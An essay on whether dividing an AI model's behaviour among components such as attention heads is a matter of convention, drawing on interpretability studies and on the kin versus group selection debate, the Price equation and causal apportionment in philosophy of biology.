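# How far attributing an AI model's behaviour to component causes is a matter of convention

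## What it means to divide an effect among its causes

In research on artificial neural networks, attribution means assigning parts of a model's output to the things that produced it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, group attribution methods by whether they credit features of the input, examples in the training data, or components inside the trained network. They list model editing, steering and regulation among the uses of attribution. The result is usually a number, but there is often more than one arithmetically exact way to divide an effect among several causes. Evolutionary biologists faced the same problem in their long dispute over kin selection and group selection, where rival formulas divided the same evolutionary change differently.

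*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of numerical preferences in language models, traced part of one preference to a single component, head 26 in layer 33. The head carried about 82% of the effect that passed through its layer and 36% of the effect that the experimenters started with. Both figures are correct because they divide the same quantity by different totals. (Together they imply that layer 33 as a whole carried about 44% of the original effect.) So "this head accounts for 82%" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what it is 82% of. Explaining what would then make the claim true is harder and requires some vocabulary.

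The *total effect* is the difference in an outcome between two stated conditions. A *partition* is a set of shares, one for each cause, that add up exactly to the total effect. An *attribution* is the amount of a model's output assigned to one input, component or learned feature (a pattern in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning). An *interaction* is the part of an effect that appears only when two or more causes change together. A matter is *conventional* when people settle it by choosing among descriptions that fit all the facts equally well, including the results of every possible intervention. If an experiment could distinguish two descriptions, the choice between them is not conventional, even if nobody has run the experiment.

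The 82% is an attribution, but it does not divide the whole effect among its causes. The experimenters did not test every neighbouring head individually, so nobody knows whether the heads' separate figures would sum to 100%.

### The parts of a network

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers, and all the intermediate ones the network computes from them, are its *activations*. The network is a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer typically contains several *attention heads* and a block called an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head as gathering information from elsewhere in the text and writing its result, a vector, into the residual stream, a running representation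 that one component after another updates. Finally, the network converts this representation into an *output score*, or logit, for each possible next token. Researchers often use the difference between two logits as their outcome, such as the right answer's logit minus a wrong one's.

There are two common ways to measure what a head does. Direct logit attribution takes the vector that the head added and converts it directly into output scores, skipping the later layers. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used it on a network that places digits in a grid, and found a head that lowers a digit's score in every cell of a column that already contains it. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with a reference value to see how the output changes. The reference may be zero or the component's average activation. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used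 zero, and also switched off randomly chosen heads for comparison.

A component's direct attribution can differ from the effect of ablating it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, the direct attributions of the heads in a layer sum exactly to the layer's attention total, so they form a partition, but only of the direct path. In one model, Gemma, ablating the late heads still changed the output even though their direct attribution was zero, because they acted through later MLPs.

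### Causes that add up and causes that interact

Suppose an outcome f depends on two causes, A and B, each absent (0) or present (1). Then

f(1,1) − f(0,0) = a + b + I

where a = f(1,0) − f(0,0) is the effect of A alone, b = f(0,1) − f(0,0) is the effect of B alone, and I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is the interaction. A partition has to put I somewhere. Give A the share a + λI and B the share b + (1 − λ)I, and the shares sum to the total for every λ. Setting λ to 0 amounts to introducing A first and B second, setting it to 1 reverses the order, and one half gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

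*Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott 2012) uses fictional earnings figures to show how widely the division of an effect can vary. Black workers earn 2 units without college and 3 with it, while white workers earn 3 without and 7 with. The total effect, from the lowest figure to the highest, is 5, of which college alone contributes 1, race alone 1 and their interaction 3. College's share can therefore be anything from 1 to 4, depending on how much of the interaction is credited to it. The four earnings figures are all the facts in the example, and they give no reason to prefer one of those answers.

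If I is zero, λ drops out. Each cause then makes the same difference whatever the other is doing, so its share is well defined as that difference. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) gives the standard example of whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law of gravity gives one force, Coulomb's law gives the other, and F = ma turns each into a component of the acceleration. The components add, so gravity's contribution equals the difference it makes. A person's height can't be divided this way between genes and environment, because there would be no height without genes or without an environment, so neither contributes an amount of its own.

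*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper) uses the building of a wall to show when an effect can be divided among its causes. If two men both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Geneticists had avoided this problem by asking instead how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with variation in genes. They answered with the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that splits the spread of a trait into components.

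Lewontin objected that this analysis answers a different question, and that its answer holds only for the population studied, because the components depend on averages over the genotypes and environments in that population. For example, the growth of two genotypes might respond differently to temperature, so that their curves cross and neither does better on average over the full range. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, one of them consistently does better, and the analysis shows a strong genetic effect with hardly any interaction. Holding the environment constant can even increase the total variance, if the chosen environment is one where the genotypes differ most. Lewontin allowed one exception, additivity, where the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment and the make-up of the population therefore does not matter. Lewontin thought biologists assumed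 additivity freely, but the few measurements available, such as those on the survival of fruit fly larvae, showed a great deal of interaction.

Sesardic (2022), in *Heritability and Causality*, replied that critics had "greatly exaggerated" such difficulties. That may be right about how often a local result misleads, but it does not help with the wall or with a model's response to one prompt, because each is a single outcome.

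Researchers who study neural networks can impose additivity, which geneticists cannot. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that replaces the MLPs with a substitute made of learned features and then freezes certain quantities, including the attention patterns, at the values they took on a given prompt. The direct interactions between features are then linear, and each feature's activity is the sum of its inputs, up to a threshold. Attribution is well defined under these conditions, as the article says. But a later article in the series acknowledged that the resulting graphs omitted key information about how the model computed its attention. The shares are exact for the frozen system, but they leave out any interaction that runs through the frozen parts.

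### Strength against a stated contrast

Perhaps we should not look for shares at all. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause present, minus its level with a stated alternative in the cause's place, with background conditions held appropriately constant. On this definition, physics and biology do not need separate notions of causal strength, though they tend to use different contrasts between cause and alternative.

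Northcott's example is a fictional corn plant 145 cm tall, grown from an expensive strain with the best of three fertilisers. Its genes made a difference of 145 cm compared with having no genes, and its environment made the same difference compared with interstellar space. Compared with the alternatives the farmer could have bought, the expensive strain made an average difference of 7.5 cm and the fertiliser one of 45 cm. Genes and environment are inseparable in the sense captured by the first two figures, but the fertiliser mattered more relative to the farmer's options.

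In the same table, the cheapest strain with the worst fertiliser grows to 75 cm, 70 cm less than the tall plant. Of that difference, 10 cm is due to the strain and 60 cm to the fertiliser, whichever is changed first. So causes can be additive over one range and interact over another, and whether their shares are well defined depends on which two conditions are compared.

Causal strength depends on a contrast, but this does not make it conventional in the sense defined above. "How much taller than with the other fertilisers?" and "how much taller than in outer space?" are different questions, each with a factual answer. However, Northcott's definition does not divide an effect among its causes. Assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone at Waterloo, each army has a strength of 1 with respect to a victory of size 1. Northcott accepts this and rejects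 the idea that causes must share a fixed amount of credit. On this view, we can still say how much difference a cause made, but we give up assigning causes percentages that must add up to 100.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation between particular events comes in degrees, though they find it plausible that one type of cause can be stronger than another across a population. They distinguish "X caused more of the pollution than Z", which compares amounts of pollution, from "X was more of a cause of the pollution than Z", which compares amounts of causing. They think we don't need amounts of causing, because whatever is supposed to make X more of a cause can do the explaining directly. Their test case is their own paper. One author might have had the idea without which it would not exist, another might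 have put in most of the hours on work that anyone could have done, and a third might have written most of the words. On their view, the question of who contributed most is incomplete until we specify what is being compared, such as hours or words.

Baron and colleagues also argue that the various measures cannot be merged into one overall ranking. They rely on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences, which shows that no method of merging rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions at once. A pluralist can answer that there are several measures of degree, each good for its own purpose, but Baron and colleagues doubt that all of them would count as causation. Both sides accept that the measures are real and that they diverge, which matters more for attribution than whether they are all called causation. The sentence Baron and colleagues prefer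 also requires that contributions add up. It makes sense to ask who caused more of the pollution because litres of toxin add up in a lake. A logit is a quantity too, but the effects of two heads on it need not add up.

### Ignorance, choice and differences between models

Lung cancer is an example in which real uncertainty and free choice are both present and can be measured separately. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from four observed risks: 0.12% for workers with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for those exposed to asbestos, and 4.51% for those with both. The total effect is 4.39 percentage points, of which 3.01 come from the interaction between the two exposures. Four rules for dividing responsibility give the following shares for a worker who had both exposures and developed cancer.

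| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only active causes count, split equally | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Larger allowance for background | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The ranges in the lower rows come from missing knowledge about the worker. Population risks do not show whether this worker would have fallen ill from one exposure alone, which leaves about 1.2 points open under those two rules. The differences between rows are far larger, up to about 30 points for smoking and 35 for background, and no discovery about the worker would remove them. If a perfect test showed that this cancer required both exposures, the first rule would give 50% to each, the second would give 30% to each and 40% to background, and the workplace rule would give 40% to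 smoking and 60% to asbestos. Some of the disagreement is about blame, since the workplace rule assigns 20% to asbestos even when smoking alone caused the cancer. But even with blame set aside, the split for a worker who needed both exposures to fall ill is still a choice.

Ignorance about networks often comes from small samples. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derive conditions under which a finite sample is enough to identify the right shortlist of attention heads. They also found that ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads in Pythia-410M, a small language model, removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect they were studying. These figures come from four different orderings of the evidence in the prompt, each with its own set of heads, so the range does not represent uncertainty about a single number.

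Attributions can also differ because the networks differ. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* used direct attribution to compare the strongest head with the strongest MLP layer. The two were comparable in Mistral, and their order in Phi was the reverse of that in other models. Attributions can also change as a single network trains. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how well a 14-million-parameter model distinguished the senses of ambiguous words over the course of training. Ablating one head in layer 3 impaired this ability early in training, and ablating the neighbouring head impaired it later. These differences are not evidence that attribution is arbitrary, because they come from different networks or from one network at different stages of training.

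### Whether, which more, how much

Elliott Sober separates three questions about causes: whether a cause contributed at all, which of two causes contributed more, and how much each contributed. If it is a fact that one cause contributed 3 units and another 2, then it is also a fact that both contributed and that the first contributed more. But there may be a fact about which cause contributed more and none about the amounts, or only a fact that both contributed. Showing that a percentage is conventional therefore does not show that it is also conventional whether a cause contributed or which contributed more.

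In the cancer figures, smoking and asbestos both contribute for every λ from 0 to 1, but which contributes more depends on λ. As λ runs from 0 to 1, smoking's share of the 4.39 points rises from 0.83 to 3.84, and asbestos receives the rest, which is never less than 0.55. Luo and colleagues also constructed a synthetic data set in which they raised the risk from asbestos alone to 4.00% and left the other risks unchanged. The interaction shrinks to −0.32, and asbestos receives between 3.56 and 3.88 points on every split. In this data set, it is a matter of fact that asbestos contributes more, just as it is that both contribute, and only the exact amounts depend on λ. In general, the ranking is the same for every λ from 0 to 1 if the two solo effects differ by more than the size of the interaction.

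The ranking was arguably factual in the original data too. Smoking adds more than asbestos when each acts alone, and also when each is added to the other, so any even-handed comparison ranks smoking higher. These two comparisons always agree when there are only two causes. With three or more, comparisons can disagree, because A may add more than B when C is absent and less when C is present.

Even to say whether a cause made a difference, we have to state what we are comparing it with. In an example that Northcott takes from Sober, Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with neither man firing, but none compared with Watson firing instead. A similar problem arises when testing a network one part at a time. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025)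 reports that ablating single heads did not significantly change the output for most samples. The paper takes this to mean that the information travels through many heads at once, so it turns to a method that ablates 75% of the heads together.

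## How one evolutionary change can be split in several ways

Biologists ran into the problem of dividing an effect while trying to explain altruism, behaviour that leaves an individual with fewer offspring and lets others have more. Natural selection favours traits whose bearers reproduce most, so altruism ought to disappear. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank, 2013) traces one early answer to the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 considered insect larvae that taste bad. A predator learns to avoid them by biting one, which probably dies, so the taste doesn't help that larva. But some larvae live in groups, and the ones the predator then leaves alone are probably the victim's siblings.

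In 1964 William Hamilton turned this kind of reasoning into a rule. Altruism increases when

rB − C > 0

where C is the cost to the altruist, B is the benefit to the recipient (both in offspring) and r is their genetic relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so helping a sibling pays if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. This is the kin selection explanation. On the rival explanation, group selection, altruists lose out to the selfish members of their own group, but groups with many altruists produce more offspring than groups with few.

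George Price, a chemist by training, wanted to check Hamilton's result. Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* recounts that Price found it grim because it seemed to leave little room for altruism beyond the family. Price's own method confirmed the result and produced an equation that covers any trait, whether altruistic, spiteful or neither. Price published the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a two-page "preliminary communication", and a 1972 paper extended it to populations divided into groups. Hamilton used the equation the same year it was published to derive the rule more cleanly and to define r exactly, as a regression coefficient that measures how far a recipient's genes depart from the population average for a given departure in the actor's. In 1975 Hamilton used the group version to study altruism in divided populations.

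### The Price equation

Take a population of parents, numbered by i. Parent i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has trait value zᵢ. Among the offspring, let qᵢ′ be the fraction descended from parent i and zᵢ′ their average trait value. Define the parent's fitness as wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, so that average fitness is 1, and write Δzᵢ for zᵢ′ − zᵢ, the difference between parent i and its offspring. The change in the population's average trait, Δz̄, is then

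Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ

= Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ

= [E(wz) − E(w)E(z)] + E(wΔz)

= Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where E is an average over parents. The third line uses the fact that E(w) is 1, and its bracket is the definition of a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is the selection term: the average rises if parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term is the transmission term, which covers systematic differences between parents and offspring. If fitness is a plain count of offspring, with average w̄, the left-hand side becomes w̄Δz̄ and the right-hand side stays the same.

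The derivation of Price's equation doesn't depend on anything specific to genes or even to biology, and the equation cannot be used by itself to make predictions. Van Veelen and colleagues complained that the equation is like a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know. On this view, the equation is useful because it defines selection and transmission for every case.

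Other definitions also add up to the total change. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, shows that the Price equation has the same form as a split of the change in a product. Suppose that half of a population carries a gene variant that adds 2 units to a trait, and that a generation later 60% carry it and it adds 3. The variant's contribution to the average rises from 1 to 1.8. If we multiply the change in frequency by the old effect, and the change in effect by the new frequency, the rise of 0.8 splits into 0.2 and 0.6. If we use the new effect and the old frequency instead, it splits into 0.3 and 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is the interaction between frequency and effect, which the first split counts under the change in effect and the second under the change in frequency. Frank also derives a version of the corresponding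 rearrangement of the Price equation, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz).

### Two partitions of one total

The dispute between kin and group selection concerns the selection term, so let offspring resemble their parents exactly. The transmission term is then zero. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, a 2021 paper on how to measure group selection, uses about the simplest fitness function that can show the problem:

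w = c₁x + c₂X

Here x is an individual's trait and X is the average trait of its group, including the individual itself. (Adding a constant to w changes none of the covariances below.)

Suppose there are two groups of four, one with three altruists and the other with one. An altruist has x = 1 and a selfish individual has x = 0, so X is 0.75 in one group and 0.25 in the other. Let c₁ = −1 and c₂ = 5. Each altruist then gives up one offspring and creates five, which are shared equally among the four members of its group.

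In the mostly altruistic group, each altruist has 2.75 offspring and the selfish member has 3.75. In the mostly selfish group, the altruist has 0.25 and each selfish member has 1.25. Altruists have fewer offspring than selfish members in both groups, so their share falls from 75% to 68.75% in the first and from 25% to 6.25% in the second. But the mostly altruistic group produces 12 of the 16 offspring, so altruists rise from 50% to 53.125% of the whole population. Multiplying this rise of 0.03125 by the average fitness of 2 gives Cov(w, x) = 0.0625, the total effect that biologists want to divide between individual and group.

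*Contextual analysis*, a method that biologists borrowed from the social sciences, fits a regression of individual fitness on the individual's own trait and its group's average. In this example the regression simply recovers c₁ and c₂. Putting the fitness function into the covariance gives

Cov(w, x) = c₁Var(x) + c₂Cov(X, x) = c₁Var(x) + c₂Var(X)

The covariance of X with x equals the variance of X because the members' traits average to X within each group. Across the eight individuals, Var(x) is 0.25 and Var(X) is 0.0625. The individual component is therefore −0.25 and the group component is +0.3125.

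The *multilevel Price partition* starts from fitness instead of the trait. It divides each individual's fitness into the average fitness of its group, W = (c₁ + c₂)X, and the individual's departure from that average, w − W = c₁(x − X). Then

Cov(w, x) = Cov(w − W, x) + Cov(W, x) = c₁(Var(x) − Var(X)) + (c₁ + c₂)Var(X)

Selection within groups comes to −0.1875 and selection between groups to +0.25. The sum is again 0.0625.

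The two partitions differ only in where they put c₁Var(X), which is −0.0625. Contextual analysis counts the whole fitness loss from altruism at the individual level. The Price partition counts part of it at the group level, because a group with more altruists has more members losing fitness, which lowers its average fitness.

As Lehtonen explains, Price first derived the partition from the top down, by treating whole groups as the parents. The two groups have average fitnesses of 3 and 1, and the covariance of these with X gives a selection term of 0.25. The transmission term is the average, across the two groups, of the group's fitness times the change in altruism between the group and its offspring. Both products, 3 × (−0.0625) and 1 × (−0.1875), equal −0.1875, so the transmission term is also −0.1875. The altruists' disadvantage within their groups therefore counts as selection if the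 units are individuals, and as imperfect transmission if the units are groups.

### When only one method finds group selection

In the altruism example, both methods show selection favouring altruism at the group level and opposing it at the individual level. With other values of c₁ and c₂, one method detects group selection and the other does not. The table uses the same eight individuals, with x = 1 now marking those with the trait in question.

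| Trait | c₁, c₂ | Total | Contextual analysis: individual + group | Price partition: within + between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | −1, 5 | 0.0625 | −0.25 + 0.3125 | −0.1875 + 0.25 |
| Non-social trait | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 | 0.1875 + 0.0625 |
| Soft selection | 1, −1 | 0.1875 | 0.25 − 0.0625 | 0.1875 + 0 |

Lehtonen gives the example of good eyesight, which can be a non-social trait, meaning that it helps its owner and doesn't affect anyone else. A group with more sharp-eyed members still has more offspring on average, and this counts as selection between groups in the Price partition. The between-group term can be positive even if a biologist draws the group boundaries arbitrarily in a population with no real groups. Lehtonen thinks it may still be reasonable to speak of selection between groups where real groups differ in eyesight, but warns against concluding that eyesight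 is an adaptation for the good of the group.

Under *soft selection*, every group has the same total output, and members compete only for shares of it. Suppose each group has enough food for exactly four offspring, and the trait is an ability to take food from other group members. No group outproduces another, so the between-group term of the Price partition is zero. But the group term in contextual analysis is negative (−0.0625), because an individual with a given level of the trait does worse among strong competitors than among weak ones.

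Biologists have cited each kind of case as a reason not to use the method that handles it badly. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating by males, uses contextual analysis because the Price partition can count a by-product of individual selection as group selection. Gardner prefers the Price partition on other grounds. Its between-group term relates a group's trait to the group's own fitness. Contextual analysis relates a group's trait to the fitness of individuals, which Gardner does not regard as group selection in any traditional sense.

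### A change of variables

The algebra behind the disagreement takes one line:

w = c₁x + c₂X = c₁(x − X) + (c₁ + c₂)X

Contextual analysis uses an individual's trait value, x, and its group's average, X. The Price partition uses X and the difference x − X. Each individual's fitness is the same under either choice. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) notes that Heisler and Damuth, the biologists who introduced contextual analysis to evolutionary research, discussed both choices of variables in 1987.

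The coefficient of X is 5 in one version and 4 in the other, although X is the same quantity in both, because each version holds a different variable constant while X varies. If x stays constant, raising X means giving an individual more altruistic companions while it behaves as before. If x − X stays constant, the individual becomes more altruistic along with its group, so it loses some fitness through its own altruism.

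Fitness here is the sum of an effect of x and an effect of X, with no interaction between them. But unlike physicists dealing with gravity and electricity, biologists have to decide what the two causes are before they can use this additivity to split the change. They can reasonably do so in more than one way, because an individual's own trait (x) is part of its group's average (X).

The variables in the Price partition are uncorrelated, so the total variance in the trait is the variance among groups plus the variance within them. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) uses this to interpret r, the relatedness in Hamilton's rule, as the fraction of the total weight on selection that falls at the group level. In the example, that fraction is 0.0625/0.25, or one quarter.

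### Hamilton's rule from the same total

Dividing the total by Var(x) gives Hamilton's rule:

Cov(w, x)/Var(x) = c₁ + c₂ · Var(X)/Var(x) = −C + rB

with C = 1, B = 5 and r = 0.25. The result is 0.25, which is positive, so altruism spreads. There need not be any family tree behind this r. The average altruist in the example belongs to a group that is 62.5% altruist, and the average selfish individual to one that is 37.5% altruist. The difference between those figures is r. Frank points out that relatedness as a ratio of variances, which suggests group selection, and relatedness as a regression between individuals, which suggests kin selection, are two expressions for one measure.

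Lehtonen writes the Price partition with the same symbols. The between-group part is (B − C)r, which is 1 in the example, and the within-group part is −C(1 − r), which is −0.75. They again add up to 0.25. Kin selection and group selection therefore give the same condition for altruism to spread, as long as the models are equally general. Gardner concludes that the decades of debate were "largely over nothing".

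There is a further complication, because X includes the individual itself. In the classical form of Hamilton's rule, relatedness is to others only. Let Y be the average trait of an individual's three companions, so that X = (x + 3Y)/4. The same fitness function becomes

w = 0.25x + 3.75Y

Lehtonen calls the regression on x and Y the neighbour approach. On average, half the companions of both altruists and selfish individuals are altruists. Relatedness to others is therefore zero, and the partition assigns 0.0625 to the individual's own trait and zero to its companions' traits. Companions strongly affect how many offspring an individual has, but this does not help altruism to spread, because altruists and selfish individuals have equally helpful companions on average.

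The individual's share of the same total is −0.25, −0.1875 or +0.0625, depending on the method. The sign changes because each altruist gets back 1.25 of the five offspring it creates, which is more than the one it gives up. If we count that return as a benefit from the group, altruism is a sacrifice that good groups make up for. But we can also count it as the individual's own gain, and then the "altruists" make no sacrifice, even though they always do worse than the selfish members of their own group.

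### Crediting the actor or the recipient

The partitions so far divide selection between individuals and groups. Biologists can also choose whose fitness an act of help counts towards. *Neighbour-modulated fitness* counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it has because others helped. *Inclusive fitness* credits the effects of help to the helper. It subtracts the offspring the helper forgoes by helping and adds the extra offspring the recipients have, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper.

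In the same example, r = 0.25. The selfish member of the mostly altruistic group has a neighbour-modulated fitness of 3.75, the highest in the population, but the inclusive fitness method assigns it 0 because its behaviour has no effects. An altruist in either group gets −1 for the cost and 5 × 0.25 for the help it gives, a total of +0.25. The two methods give different values for nearly every individual, but the covariance of these inclusive fitness effects with x is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, the same total as before.

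Hamilton preferred inclusive fitness because it connects each effect with the behaviour that produced it. Frank came to prefer neighbour-modulated fitness, which he called direct fitness, after working on altruism between species. An animal that helps a member of another species cannot pass on its genes through the recipient, so its inclusive fitness gains nothing from helping. Helping can still spread if helpful individuals tend to have helpful partners. The condition is again rB − C > 0, but r now measures how closely the partners' behaviour matches rather than how many genes they share. Frank therefore treats inclusive fitness as a special case. The choice between the two methods is a matter of convention only where both apply, and whether both apply depends on who interacts with whom and how traits pass to the next generation.

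### Frank's general claim

Frank writes in the 2013 history, "It is always possible to separate total effects into different component causes." Different separations emphasise different aspects of a problem, and people's choice among them reflects their goals, interests and biases. For example, a biologist can explain fitness by an individual's own trait and its group's average, or by its own trait, its mother's trait and the temperature, and put either regression into the Price equation. The field study *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* replaced group averages with features of the group as a whole.

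If many partitions are correct, people need another reason to choose one. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) proposes that a partition is worth having if it makes a problem clearer or a calculation easier. The article treats contextual analysis as an extension of the Price equation that adds a particular model of fitness to an equation that was already true, whereas the philosopher Samir Okasha had presented it as an alternative.

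Frank thinks some partitions are better than others. In work on the sex ratios of fig wasps, Frank started with groups but gave them up. Competition between males may happen at one distance, competition between females at another, and mating at a third, so no single set of groups fits all three. Correlations between individuals can describe each process separately. This is a strong practical argument for using correlations, but it does not show that the group partition is wrong in a population with one clear set of groups, like the two groups of four.

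Frank also believes that biologists using different approaches nearly always make the same predictions about how traits will evolve. When predictions do differ, the reason can be an ordinary difference in assumptions. Hamilton and Robert May calculated what fraction of offspring should leave home if dispersing carries a risk of death c. For one sexual species they got (1 − 2c)/(1 − 2c²). A later and more elaborate genetic analysis by Motro gave (1 − 4c)/(1 − 4c²), and Motro concluded that the simpler method had failed. If a fifth of dispersers die, the formulas predict that 65% and 24% of offspring should disperse. Frank showed that both are cases of one formula, (r − c)/(r − c²). Hamilton and May had assumed that mothers mate once, so competing offspring are full siblings and r is one half. Motro had implicitly assumed that mothers mate several times, so competing offspring are half-siblings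 and r is one quarter.

A biologist could learn which assumption holds for a given species by observing how often its females mate. But counting offspring in the two groups of four cannot show whether −0.25 and +0.3125 is a better split than −0.1875 and +0.25, because both follow from the same fitness function. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* argues that experiments on the mechanism could show which is better. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 68 studies that take a position on whether the rival approaches are equivalent. Twelve said they are, without qualification, three said they are not, and the other 53 said that it depends on the case or that the equivalence is only mathematical.

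## Whether the biological partitions state facts or conventions

The two groups of four in the altruism example have two complete descriptions. An individualist lists how many offspring each type has in each group. A multilevel theorist lists each group's total output and the altruists' share of it. Each list can be calculated from the other. For example, the three altruists in the mostly altruistic group have 2.75 offspring each, which makes 8.25, or 68.75% of the group's 12. In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proved general equivalences of this kind between models that assign fitness to groups and models that don't. They recommended switching between the two kinds of model, because each can make something obvious that is hard to see in the other.

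Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from such equivalences. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher wrote in 1988 that there is "no privileged way to segment the causal chain" (quoted in Boucher 2020, *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection*). The biologist Richard Dawkins had already similarly defended the gene's-eye view of evolution as a helpful way of looking at the facts, but no more correct than the orthodox view. On this position, biologists can disagree about the level at which selection acts without disagreeing about anything in nature.

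One copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Some realists hold that a cause must promote its effect in at least one background and never hinder it in another. By that standard, the variant is not a cause of its own spread, and selection must act on the pair of genes. But a biologist can treat the partner gene as part of the variant's environment, and say that the variant does well in one environment and badly in the other. *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection* (Waters 1991) rejects both the standard and the assumption behind it, that every selection process has one correct list of forces and levels.

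The equivalence proofs are sound, but they are about descriptions of fitness. Neither of the two lists in the altruism example divides the rise in altruism between individuals and groups, so their equivalence doesn't settle whether there is a correct way to divide it.

### Averages and causes

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist and a realist about levels of selection, accused the gene's-eye view of confusing causation with bookkeeping. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made a similar complaint about individualist accounts of altruism. In the two groups of four, the average altruist has 2.125 offspring and the average selfish individual has 1.875. Sober and Wilson use the term "averaging fallacy" for inferring from these figures that altruism spread by individual selection, because the averages hide two opposing processes, just as the net force on an object hides the component forces.

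Sterelny and Paul Griffiths replied that an individualist doesn't have to average. They imagined beavers that differ in how willing they are to help build dams. A beaver's fitness depends partly on its companions, since every beaver gains from living with builders, and partly on its own role, since shirkers avoid the work. Shirkers among builders do best, but they are rare because builders tend to live with builders. This account includes both processes and never assigns fitness to a group. Sober and Wilson accepted that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had also avoided the crudest form of the fallacy, but still insisted that whether group selection took place is a question of fact.

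In a 2011 essay on Okasha's book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Sober argued that the two sides define "individual selection" differently. One definition compares the average number of offspring of altruists and selfish individuals across the whole population, while the other compares altruists with the selfish members of their own group. Individual selection favoured altruism in the example under the first definition and opposed it under the second, and both statements are true of the same eight individuals. Once people agree on a definition, it can be a fact that group selection occurred even if there is no fact about how much of the change it produced. In his *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha agreed with many of their points.

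Boucher thinks one has to choose between realism and pluralism. If group selection really occurred, then a model that leaves it out is wrong, and can't be an equally good perspective. Boucher therefore calls Sober and Wilson's pluralism a kind of monism in disguise. This is a good argument against being both a realist and a pluralist about a single question. It has less force against someone who is a realist about whether group selection occurred but a conventionalist about how large a share to assign it.

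### Testing the partitions on cases

If there is a correct partition, perhaps biologists can find it by checking each candidate against cases where the answer seems clear. Okasha did this and judged contextual analysis "on balance preferable" to the Price partition, mainly because of how it handles by-products. When a trait such as good eyesight helps only its owner, contextual analysis assigns nothing to the group, whereas the Price partition assigns the group a share.

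Okasha made an exception for soft selection, where the Price partition gives the intuitive answer. Contextual analysis also gives a counterintuitive result when the groups are organisms and the individuals are the genes inside them. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* discusses Okasha's example, in which organisms with gene pairs AA, AB and BB produce 4, 3 and 2 gametes (eggs or sperm). In AB organisms, A gets into two of the three gametes, so every A leaves two copies and every B leaves one, whatever its partner. Contextual analysis finds no selection between organisms, because the partner makes no difference. Yet some organisms clearly produce more gametes than others, and A clearly has an unfair advantage over B inside AB organisms. The Price partition finds selection at both levels.

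The fitness function in this example is the same as the one for good eyesight. In both, the trait adds one offspring, whatever its bearer is grouped with. But most people who consider the two cases want to say that groups play no part in the evolution of eyesight and that organisms do play a part in the evolution of genes. Since the fitness figures are the same, those judgements must come from what people believe about the mechanism that produces the figures.

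Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, rejects Okasha's exception for soft selection. Bourrat argues that the Price partition gives the right answer under soft selection for the wrong reason, since it can never detect by-products. Bourrat thinks contextual analysis and the neighbour approach fail too, because under soft selection they break the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Bourrat recommends a fourth method, the hierarchical linear model, which is common in the social sciences. This model also gives a counterintuitive answer in some cases where genes cheat, but Bourrat replies that those cases involve a different kind of multilevel selection, in which a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces. Defending each method so far has required explaining why some case should not count against it, so intuitions about cases have not singled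 out one partition.

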